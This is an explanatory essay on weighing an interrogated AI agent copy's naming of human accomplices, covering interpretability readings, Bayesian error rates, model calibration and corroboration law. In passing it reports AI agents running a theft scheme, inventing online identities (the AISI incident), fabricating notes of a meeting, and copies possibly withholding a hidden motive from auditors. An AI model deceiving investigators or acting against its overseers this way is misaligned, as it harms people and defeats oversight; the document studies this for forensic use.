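To get a reading, investigators need the model's weights and an autoencoder trained for that model. Anthropic has released some autoencoders for open models. Training a new one is expensive, and each reading covers a single activation at one layer. It makes sense to take readings at a few important moments, such as when a copy says it doesn't know who collected the boxes.

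Suppose readings from many points in that answer mention a courier and hiding something. This is a reason to search the agent's files again for courier accounts and to consider that the copy may be withholding something, but it isn't evidence against any particular courier. Investigators should take the same readings while a copy answers questions about an invented plot. If couriers and concealment come up there too, the questions probably prompted them. A lack of suspicious themes doesn't clear the copy, because Anthropic's auditor missed the hidden motive in at least 85% of attempts even with readings.

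A better test is to change a signal inside the model and see whether the answer changes with it. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers thought the model first worked out "Texas" internally. When they replaced the signal for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had been wrong about the signal, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

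Investigators can do something similar with the text in a copy's files, without an autoencoder. Suppose the copy says that Owen Pritchard collected the boxes, and the only apparent source is a message signed with his name. The investigators change the signature to "Martin Hale" in a fresh duplicate and ask it the same open question. They repeat this several times with each version, because answers may vary by chance.

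If the copies now name Martin Hale, they are getting the name from that message. If they still name Owen Pritchard, the name has another source, and investigators should look for other notes or summaries that mention him. If the copies still name him after investigators remove every mention of him from the text they can read, the name comes from the weights. None of these results shows who sent the message, so investigators still need the account and phone records to find out whether Owen wrote it.

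## Working out how likely it is that a named person was involved

Careful questioning makes wrong names less common but won't eliminate them, so investigators need to estimate how likely it is that a named person was an accomplice. That depends on how often the copy names innocent people and on how many innocent people it could have named.

### An example with 400 contacts

Suppose server logs show that an agent dealt with 400 people. Investigators think about eight of them were accomplices, perhaps because the scheme included eight jobs that nobody could have done innocently. The other 392 count as uninvolved, even if some, like Sam Doyle, handled stolen goods without knowing it. When investigators question the copy, it names 60% of the accomplices and 1% of the uninvolved contacts. All figures in this example are assumed unless they come from a named study.

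Before the copy answers, the odds that any one contact was an accomplice are 8 to 392, or 1 to 49. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person was involved than if not. Here the evidence is that the copy named the person, so the ratio is 60% ÷ 1%, or 60. Bayes' rule, which Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, explain for forensic experts, combines the two:

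posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 1/49 × 60, or about 1.22. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 55%.

Counting people leads to the same answer:

| | Accomplices | Uninvolved contacts |
|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 8 | 392 |
| Named by the copy, on average | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The copy names 8.7 people on average, of whom 4.8 (55%) are accomplices. Investigators who get nine names from the interview should expect about four to be wrong.

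If the copy names 3% of uninvolved contacts instead of 1%, the expected number of false names rises to 11.8 and the probability that a named person was involved falls to 29%. A 3% error rate has this large an effect because there are 49 times as many uninvolved contacts as accomplices.

If the copy names only 1% of uninvolved people, a person it names is not necessarily 99% likely to be guilty. Assuming otherwise is called the prosecutor's fallacy, although *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have used it too. The Open University gives the example of *R v Deen*, an English rape case. A DNA expert put the probability of a positive test at 1 in 3 million, then wrongly gave the same figure for the chance that the DNA came from anyone other than Andrew Deen. The judge repeated the error, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

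### A name without a contact list

Investigators can also use the list of contacts to work out which Owen Pritchard the copy means. Suppose they have lost the logs, and 50 people in the country have that name. If an Owen Pritchard certainly helped, each of the 50 has a 2% chance of being him. If the name has a 55% chance of being right, each has a chance of about 1%. If one of them has a conviction for theft, he is somewhat more likely to be the helper, but the copy's answer doesn't distinguish him from the other 49.

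Default names are a problem even when the list is complete. Suppose one of the 400 contacts is actually named Elena Vasquez, and the copy would produce her name in 20% of interviews even if she were innocent. The likelihood ratio for her is then 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, so the probability that she was an accomplice is about 6%, not 55%.

### Measuring how often the copy names the wrong people

Investigators can measure the rates, rather than assume them, by staging recruitments. They run copies of the agent in a simulated marketplace, where actors or other software play the contacts. Some contacts learn what the job is for and agree to it, while others believe it's legitimate. Investigators then put the copies' records through whatever happened to the real ones, such as repeated summarising or the loss of the original messages, and question the copies with the script they use in the real case. Because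 they know who agreed to what, they can count how many accomplices and how many innocent people the copies name.

Tests with fillers and invented plots measure only the false-naming rate, but they use the seized system's real files. If the copy names 4 of 200 fillers, that rate is about 2%.

A result of zero still leaves some doubt. Suppose the copy names nobody in 300 independent trials. The highest false-naming rate *p* that remains reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, solves:

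(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error. PCAST, a council that advised the US president on science, also noted that the size of a study testing forensic examiners limits how low an error rate it can establish.

The trials must also be independent. If investigators ask about the same ten fillers 30 times each, they have run 300 sessions but learned about only ten people. A copy with a misleading note about an eleventh person might still name that person every time.

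The main weakness of staged cases is that they may not resemble the real one. Actors may write clearer messages than real couriers do, and a three-day staged scheme won't produce the mass of disordered notes that a real one leaves after three months. Forensic science has the same difficulty with black-box studies, in which examiners judge samples whose true source only the researchers know. Lund and Iyer warn that the error rate depends partly on which test cases somebody chooses. Cuellar, Vanderplas and Luby (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, criticise all such studies in their field. Investigators can reduce the problem by staging several quite different schemes and reporting the worst false-naming rate as well as the average.

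An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose the copy names 5.5% of the uninvolved contacts who handled the stolen goods and 0.5% of those who didn't. If one uninvolved contact in ten handled the goods, the average is still 1%. For Sam Doyle, who did handle them, the relevant figure is 5.5%, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 60 to about 11. But someone who handled the goods is more likely than the average contact to have been an accomplice, so investigators need to work out the prior odds for that group too.

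A copy might also be more likely to name people whose surnames it associates with a certain kind of crime. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on invented biographies in which surnames correlated with facts such as a person's birthplace. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models answered "I don't know" about people they had never encountered. Larger models did no better. Nobody has tested this with accomplices, but investigators can check for it by including fillers with a similar range of surnames to the real contacts.

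### Why repeated answers add little

An investigator who doubts a name will probably ask a fresh copy of the system. Suppose a true name comes up again in 95% of fresh runs and a false one in 80%. The likelihood ratio for a repeat is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19, so a repeat raises the probability that the person was involved only from 55% to 59%.

Further repeats may add nothing. Perhaps four in five false names come from something fixed, such as a wrong note, and recur every time, while the rest are random guesses that never recur. If true names also recur either every time or never, the first repeat rules out the random guesses and the next hundred leave the probability at 59%. An investigator who treated 20 repeats as independent, and multiplied the odds by 1.19 for each, would get 97%.

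Investigators learn more when a name fails to recur than when it does. Only 5% of true names fail to recur, compared with 20% of false ones, so a single failure lowers the probability that the person was involved from 55% to 23%.

The assumed 95% and 80% are close to what one large study implies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that a graduate class collected by putting exam questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On the science questions, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding's figures imply that this much agreement was only about 1.2 times as likely for right answers as for wrong ones. In a smaller test of newer models, the same calculation gives about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement was a better sign of a right answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6,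 whose highly consistent answers were wrong 20% of the time.

The science questions had only four possible answers, which makes repeated errors more likely. On competition mathematics, where an answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, the models' wrong answers were often more scattered. A question about who drove the van is also open-ended, so a repeated name could be stronger evidence than these ratios suggest. But models also repeat errors on open questions. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), models had to find internet addresses hidden in malicious code. One address that wasn't in the code was reported 206 times, making up over 95% of the false reports.

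Better models don't necessarily repeat fewer mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and looked for errors that stayed the same in all 15 extra attempts. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between attempts, but about as many of the constant ones. Checking for changes of meaning between answers caught the varying errors well but did no better than chance on the constant ones. In tests that included GPT-5, Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for constant errors. The more often the subjects of a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more consistently the models gave that answer, even when it was wrong.

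How often false names recur also depends on the model. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that when two models, LLaDA and Dream, made things up, LLaDA mostly repeated a single wrong answer on 69.8% of the questions and Dream on 19.1%. Investigators therefore need to count how often the questioned copy itself repeats the wrong names it gives in staged cases.

Human witnesses can present a similar problem. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) considered a police line-up with a 1% chance of being so badly arranged that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because honest witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests a bad line-up.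 Gunn and colleagues mention an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty of a capital crime. A false entry in a memory store has the same effect as a badly arranged line-up, since every fresh copy of the AI reads it.

### Agreement between different models

Investigators could also give the files to another company's model and see whether it picks out the same people. This is better than asking the same model twice, but how much better depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

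chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models name 60% of accomplices and 1% of uninvolved contacts. If their choices were independent, both would name the same uninvolved contact only 0.01% of the time, and a contact named by both would be an accomplice with probability 99%. With a correlation of 0.3, which is near the values that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both would name 0.31% of the uninvolved contacts and 43% of the accomplices. Among the 400 contacts, that is about 1.2 uninvolved people and 3.5 accomplices, so the probability falls to 74%.

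Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false statement. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

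Other tests have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, so replacing both models with more accurate ones may not make their errors more independent.

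Different models can invent the same names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models from four companies nearly 40,000 programming questions each, and all five made up the same 104 software package names. But most invented names probably aren't shared so widely. In an earlier study that Churilov cites, 81% of them each came from only one model. Tan and colleagues also found little overlap between two models' errors. A Llama model consistently made the same error as a Qwen model on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model kept repeating an error.

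A second model is most useful for catching default names, because Claude and Gemini default to different names. It's least useful when the error is in the files. If an entry in the memory store wrongly lists Priya Nair as the van's driver, any competent model that reads it will name her, and the correlation between the models will be close to 1.

### What the copy's confidence is worth

If a copy states 90% confidence that Owen Pritchard was involved, investigators shouldn't report 90% as the probability that he was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap was wider on hard questions. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%.

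The models' confidence still rose and fell with their accuracy, so it can carry some information, though how much varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models using the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models did worse than 0.1875.

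A model had no way of knowing the answers to some of these questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models usually gave about 25% on these, which is encouraging for cases where a copy has lost its records. But Zhou and Medina (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading material in the prompt often made models confidently wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models have an internal signal of how likely they are to be right, but that the confidence they state hardly reflects it.

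Investigators can treat stated confidence as evidence and measure its likelihood ratio in staged cases. If the copy attaches 90% confidence to 70% of its true names and 50% of its false ones, the ratio is 1.4. A stated confidence of 90% would then raise the probability that a named contact was involved from 55% to 63%.

### What an independent payment record adds

Suppose investigators search bank data, which the model neither wrote nor read, for payments that connect each contact with the crime. They find one for 40% of accomplices and 0.5% of uninvolved contacts. The likelihood ratio is 80, so finding such a payment raises the probability that a named person was involved from 55% to 99%. One payment record is much stronger evidence than any number of repeated interviews, because whatever made the copy give a wrong name is unlikely to have also put money in that person's account. If investigators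 find nothing, the probability falls only to 42%, since most accomplices have no such record either.

The 0.5% has to be the rate for the search that investigators actually carry out. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), which examines suspected killings by medical staff, describes how investigators who favour a theory look for supporting evidence and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Once the copy has named Priya Nair, investigators may search five years of her accounts and find a payment that looks suspicious. If a search that thorough would find something suspicious for 5% of innocent people, the ratio falls from 80 to 8 and the probability from 99% to 91%. Investigators can estimate the right rate by searching the accounts of some cleared contacts just as thoroughly, ideally using staff who don't know which people the copy named.

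### Whether the numbers are too precise

A figure like 55% can look far more certain than it is, because nobody will know that exactly eight contacts were accomplices or that the copy names exactly 1% of innocent people. Lund and Iyer raise a similar objection to experts who give a court a single likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the expert's own choices, and jurors who would have chosen differently have no reason to adopt it. An earlier version of their argument, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), uses measurements of glass to show that several reasonable statistical models can fit the same data and give very different ratios.

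Their remedy is to state the assumptions and show how the result changes when they change. In the example, investigators might vary one assumption at a time and keep the others at their original values:

| Assumption | Range tried | Probability from the name alone | With a payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplices among the 400 contacts | 4 to 16 | 38% to 71% | 98% to over 99% |
| Share of accomplices the copy names | 40% to 80% | 45% to 62% | 98% to 99% |
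| False-naming rate | 3% down to 0.3% | 29% to 80% | 97% to over 99% |
| Uninvolved people with a matching payment | 5% down to 0.5% | 55% | 91% to 99% |

When the AI's naming of someone is the only evidence, the false-naming rate matters most, so investigators with an extra week should test more fillers rather than refine their guess about the number of accomplices. Once they also have a payment record, what matters most is the chance that an innocent person would match it.

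Several assumptions may be wrong at once. If all take their least favourable values, the name alone gives a probability of 12%, and the name with a payment record gives 52%. With the most favourable values, the name alone gives 92%. An investigator who reports only "55%" hides this range from whoever decides what happens to Owen Pritchard.

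## What counts as corroboration

Corroboration here means evidence that connects the named person with the act and comes from a source independent of the model. In the example with 400 contacts, one matching payment record met this definition and was stronger evidence than any number of repeated interviews. Courts have argued for centuries about what qualifies as corroboration, because criminals in custody often name other people.

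### Rules for accomplices who name others

Under Article 31 of the Carolina, the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued for the Holy Roman Empire in 1532, a proven offender's naming of a helper counted only if certain conditions were met. The interrogators had to ask in general terms who had helped, without suggesting the name. They then had to ask how, where and when the person had helped, find out whether the two were enemies, and consider whether the named person seemed capable of the crime. The offender also had to stand by what he had said.

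The procedure was brutal because interrogators could use torture during questioning, but even a name that met every condition was not enough to convict anyone. It gave the court grounds to torture the named person, but a conviction still required a confession or at least two good witnesses.

Most of these conditions would work for questioning a copy of the AI system, especially the ban on suggesting names. The exception is the condition that the accuser stand by the accusation, because a copy that reads the same false note every time will repeat the same accusation, whether or not it is true.

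English courts let juries convict on an accomplice's word alone, but came to expect judges to warn them of the danger. In *R v Baskerville* (1916), two boys had testified against Baskerville, who was accused of gross indecency with them, and the law counted the boys as accomplices. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that corroboration must be independent evidence that connects the accused with the crime, not just evidence that somebody committed it. A letter in Baskerville's handwriting met the test.

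Lord Abinger explained the reason in *R v Farler* (1837). A man who took part in a crime can always describe it accurately, so confirming his description doesn't show that he is right about who was with him. The same is true of a copy that can still read the agent's messages. It may correctly describe when the boxes left the warehouse, how, and through which door, but investigators who check these details will confirm only the theft, not whether Owen Pritchard took part in it.

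Parliament abolished the compulsory warning in 1994. Judges now decide whether a jury needs one, and the Court of Appeal held in *R v Makanjuola* (1995) that they should have some evidence that the witness may be unreliable before giving one. The fact that the witness was an accomplice is not necessarily enough.

Some American states are stricter. Section 1111 of the California Penal Code and article 38.14 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure both forbid a conviction on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the offence. Courts there set that testimony aside and look at the remaining evidence. They also don't let one accomplice corroborate another, which would be a good rule for two copies of the same AI system. Federal courts require no corroboration. In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Supreme Court held that jurors may convict on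 an accomplice's word if they believe it, though it approved of warning them to be careful.

California requires corroboration of an accomplice's testimony, but this rule might not protect someone whom an AI system names. It defines an accomplice as a person liable to prosecution for the same offence, and nobody can prosecute an AI system. Read literally, the rule would therefore not apply to the system's testimony.

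### Tips that get the innocent details right

With informants, the problem arises earlier, when the police have a tip and want to search somebody. In 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of dealing drugs. According to the letter, Sue would drive their car to Florida and leave it there to be loaded with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back. Officers found that Lance had flown to West Palm Beach, spent the night in a room booked in his wife's name, and set off north by car the next morning.

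In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs justified a search warrant after police confirmed some of the travel plans it described. Flying to Florida is legal, but someone who could predict the couple's odd travel arrangements probably also had good information about the drugs.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), by contrast, the Court ruled unanimously that a search was unlawful. An anonymous caller had told the police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop with a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who matched the description, searched him and found a gun. The shirt and the bus stop had helped them find the right person, but gave them no reason to think that the caller knew about a gun. It made no difference that the caller turned out to be right, because the officers needed their reasons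 before they searched.

If a copy correctly describes Priya Nair's job and the van she rented, those details are like the plaid shirt. A detail only an insider could know is more like the Gateses' travel plans, but it shows only that the agent dealt with the person, as the code for the loading bay does.

### Which reasons carry over to a sincere model

The most familiar reason for distrusting accomplices is that they may have a motive to lie. A man facing prison may accuse somebody innocent to protect a friend or to get a shorter sentence. A copy that makes an honest mistake has no such motive, so this reason applies only to the extent that investigators can't rule out deceit. If motive were the only reason to require corroboration, a sincere copy would need less of it than a human accomplice does.

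But courts also worry about honest witnesses who are wrong, and they rely on cross-examination to find them. Suppose a human accomplice testifies that Owen drove the van. A defence lawyer can ask what Owen was wearing, whether he smoked, and who closed the doors. If the witness was there, he saw far more than he has told anyone, so he can answer new questions from memory. The lawyer can compare his answers with other facts, and a witness who wasn't there will sooner or later get something wrong.

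In most cases the agent never saw Owen. It received its information about him as text, and if that text is gone, the copy has no other memory of him for a lawyer to question it about. If the lawyer asks about Owen's jacket, the copy can decline to answer or make something up. A made-up answer would show that the copy confabulates, but the lawyer could have shown that by asking about an invented plot.

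Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the US rules of evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) accepts that nobody can cross-examine an AI process and calls this a concern. The committee's draft notes suggest that judges tell jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. A defendant might still challenge the output with reports, expert testimony or earlier inconsistent answers.

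A defendant could also test the copy on a thousand staged cases and count its mistakes, which no court would allow with a human witness. The prosecution would have to hand over a duplicate with all its files. The test would measure how often the copy is wrong in general, whereas cross-examination can sometimes show that a witness is wrong about the defendant. Losing that chance is serious for someone the copy has named by mistake, and corroboration has to make up for it.

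### The presumption that computers work

English courts also presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

The law used to be more demanding. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti tells the House of Lords that section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults hadn't affected its output. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, and the presumption took its place.

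From that same year, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied on the presumption in these cases. Courts imprisoned some defendants and confiscated the property of others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, concluded that errors in the software could have caused the shortfalls.

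Under the presumption, each postmaster had to find evidence of a fault in a system they had no practical way to examine. A person named by a copy of an AI system under questioning would be in much the same position if the police were the only ones who could run that copy.

Horizon's figures were wrong even though they didn't come from a language model, so the records that investigators might use to check a copy can be wrong too. Before investigators treat a server log as corroboration, they should find out whether the system that produced it had known faults and whether another company's records agree with the log. Two records may share an error if one system imported its data from the other.

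The presumption hardly makes sense for language models. A model can make up a surname without malfunctioning, so proof that the computer was working properly would give a court no evidence about Owen Pritchard. Probable Futures, an academic project that answered the ministry's call for evidence, argued that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for AI systems whose outputs are uncertain.

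Reform has been slow. The ministry stopped taking evidence in April 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, and in March she proposed a different scheme that would have required a court to be satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Keen said that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear" and that the government had had long enough to consider it.

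Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the postmasters, left a meeting with the minister under the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also passed on her department's comparison with other countries, which appears in Parallel Parliament. In France the prosecution must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning.

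The bill became the Victims and Courts Act in May 2026, according to UK Parliament, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. But no rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the police example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

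Rule 707 would close part of this gap. It would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a human would count as expert opinion. In the latest draft, which Furman sets out, the party must show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. This would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The other side must also receive reasonable notice.

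The committee's draft notes list questions for judges, and several of them would be useful for a questioned copy:

- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can somebody else reproduce the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and can the other side get access to it?

However, Rule 707 might not apply to the copy's most important statements. "Owen Pritchard collected the boxes" is the kind of thing an ordinary witness says, while "The messages suggest that he knew they were stolen" is closer to an expert's opinion. A prosecutor could argue that the rule doesn't cover the first statement, even though the copy may have produced both in the same way.

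Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to use AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other critics said the original wording, "machine-generated evidence", was far too broad, and the new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead.

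The rule is still a draft. Furman's committee decided in May 2026 not to send the revised version for another round of public comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed in June to take no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The drafting committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

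So neither country has a settled rule for a case like Owen's, and a court would have to choose its own approach.

### Exclude it, weigh it or measure it

One option is to keep the copy's accusation out of court. Nobody can cross-examine the copy, jurors may trust it too much, and a prosecutor with good independent evidence hardly needs the accusation. Investigators could still use the name as a lead. If they found a bank transfer, the prosecutor could present it without mentioning what the copy said.

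But a complete ban would sometimes hurt defendants. Suppose the copy states that the agent told Sam Doyle, the warehouse clerk, that the goods were legitimate. Doyle's lawyer would want the jury to hear that. The ban could cover only accusations, but the copy would be no more reliable when it cleared someone, and prosecutors would complain that jurors were hearing half of its account.

Another option is to let the jury weigh the name with everything else, as federal courts do with human accomplices. This is more flexible than a rigid rule, which might treat a name with no visible source like one the copy quotes from a courier's own message, even though the quoted name deserves more weight. But jurors' experience of judging whether people are lying or mistaken gives them little help here, because a copy that has lost its records may sound just as fluent and modest as one that has kept them.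 Once jurors have heard the name, they may also see guilt in evidence they would otherwise have thought innocent.

Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, a middle course between excluding them and weighing them freely. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, but the law allows many exceptions, and courts could use the same framework to admit some AI statements and exclude others. Furman's report questions whether the hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is no use with an AI. Bellin's approach could still work as a filter, but it would need exceptions based on how the copy got the name, since most existing exceptions rest on assumptions about people, such as that they rarely invent a confession that could send them to prison.

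The remaining option is to admit the name together with its measured error rate. The prosecution would have to report how often the copy names someone falsely, how often it names real accomplices, and how the testers measured both. The draft notes to Rule 707 support this option, because under them low error rates in validation studies can show that an unexplained process is reliable.

The rates come from staged schemes and fillers, and may not hold for a clerk who handled the stolen goods himself. A juror who hears "1%" may also mistake it for a 99% chance of guilt. LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers' groups, questions whether anyone can properly challenge at trial AI evidence admitted under Rule 707 if there is no expert to cross-examine. The people who ran the tests could give evidence, so the defence could at least question somebody about the method.

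Measuring seems the best of these options, because under the others the effect of the name depends too much on how convincing the copy sounds. If the prosecution can't produce a credible error rate, that is a good reason to exclude the accusation. But the choice matters less than it might, because the prosecution would still need independent evidence whichever option the court chose. With the assumptions in the earlier example, the name alone left about a 55% chance that the person was an accomplice, and no criminal court should convict on that.

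### Independent and dependent evidence

Investigators can test each piece of evidence by asking whether it would look the same if the copy were wrong about the person. A note in the agent's memory store that names Owen would still be there if the model had made him up, just as Project Vend's notes described a meeting that never took place. A transfer from the agent's account to Owen's would be hard to explain if the agent had never dealt with him.

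Many items are partly independent, because a bank or server made the record but the agent supplied some of the words in it.

| Evidence | What can corroborate the name | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The date, the amount and the account that received the money | The payment description, if the agent typed it |
| Server log | The time and network address of a login | A display name or message that the agent wrote |
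| Device | Messages the person sent and places the phone went | A file the agent sent and nobody opened |
| Travel | A boarding scan, a toll record or camera footage | A booking the agent made in the person's name |
| Witness | A name the witness gave before hearing it from anyone else | Agreement after an investigator has supplied the name |
| The agent's notes and summaries | Nothing | The whole text |
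| Other copies, or another model given the same files | Nothing | Agreement about the name |
| Activation readings | Nothing | Any name or role in the description |

Accounts need particular care. In the AISI incident, an agent invented several online identities to support its own proposal, so an account called "owen.pritchard" may have had no human behind it. If the account always logged in from the agent's own server, it was probably the agent's. If it logged in from a phone that was at Owen's house every night, that is good reason to connect it with him or someone he lives with.

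Witnesses can repeat the agent's mistakes even when the police haven't suggested a name. Suppose Sam Doyle tells detectives, before they have mentioned anyone, that a man called Owen collected the boxes. If Doyle never met the driver and knows the name only because the agent wrote "Owen will be there at six", his account is not independent evidence. Detectives should ask every witness how they know what they say, and check whether they had contact with the agent before the interview. They should also record when each witness first heard the name and from whom. A witness who saw the driver and describes him before hearing any name is much more useful.

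Evidence that investigators find because of the copy's answer can still be independent of that answer. If the copy names Owen in June, and his bank then produces a record of a payment made in May, the copy can't have influenced the record. It influenced only where investigators looked and how hard, which affects how likely a coincidental match is.

Independent evidence is corroboration only if it also connects the person with the act. The rental company's record shows beyond doubt that Priya Nair hired a van that week, but so did thousands of other people. The record would become corroboration if the van's tracker placed the van at the warehouse while somebody was loading the boxes, though investigators would still need to know whether she was driving.

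Evidence of what Sam Doyle knew could corroborate the claim that he was an accomplice. The door's log adds nothing, because nobody disputes that he opened the loading bay. A message on his phone asking a friend whether the police ever check that warehouse would help, as would a payment far above his wages for opening one door, or camera footage of him covering the number plates. Some of this could have an innocent explanation, and investigators should ask him for one before they count it.

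### Accomplices who leave no other trace

A critic might object that requiring corroboration protects the most skilful criminals. A careful accomplice uses a borrowed phone, takes payment in cryptocurrency, stays away from cameras and deletes every message. If only the copy can name him, the requirement lets him go free.

This argument works better for human conspiracies than for ones an AI agent runs. Two people can plan a robbery in a pub and pay each other in cash. An agent has to reach its helpers through a marketplace, a phone network or a messaging service, and pay them through something its software can operate. The helper usually then does something physical, since that is why the agent needed a human. All of this leaves records with companies that neither the agent nor the helper controls, though the companies may since have deleted them.

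Corroboration is harder when the records identify an account but not its owner. Investigators might know that "op_courier" confirmed the pickup, but only the copy's answer links that account to Owen Pritchard. The agent could have learned the owner's name only from something it received, such as a signed message, a photograph of a driving licence or the name on a payment. If it received nothing of the kind, the copy's answer is a guess. Otherwise, investigators have a specific record to look for, which the company that carried the message or checked the licence may still have.

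That leaves cases in which the agent really did learn who the accomplice was, and every other record has since disappeared. They will happen, but investigators shouldn't assume that they are common. Suppose there are four kinds of independent record, and each turns up for 40% of accomplices. If the four were unrelated, only about 13% of accomplices would have none of them:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

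The true share would probably be higher, because someone who is careful about phones is likely to be careful about money too. Searching more widely also produces more false matches. If each search wrongly matches 0.5% of uninvolved people, about 2% of them will match at least one of the four searches.

Some accomplices will therefore escape. California and Texas accept this when the only witness is a human accomplice. There is more reason to accept it when the witness is a copy, because an invented helper or an innocent stranger would also leave no trace of having helped. If investigators treat Owen's lack of records as proof that he was careful, no search could ever clear him.

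## Deciding what may be done to a named person

When a copy names Owen Pritchard, investigators can take many steps short of arresting him, such as asking a phone company to keep its records, looking for a payment or inviting him to talk. Some of these steps would barely harm an innocent man, but others could get him fired, so the evidence required should rise with the harm a step could do.

### A ladder of measures

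| Measure | Harm to an innocent person | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | Almost none, since a company only keeps data it already has | Yes, by deleting them later | The name alone |
| Discreet check | Some loss of privacy | Mostly, if nobody else hears of it | The name, once investigators know which person it means |
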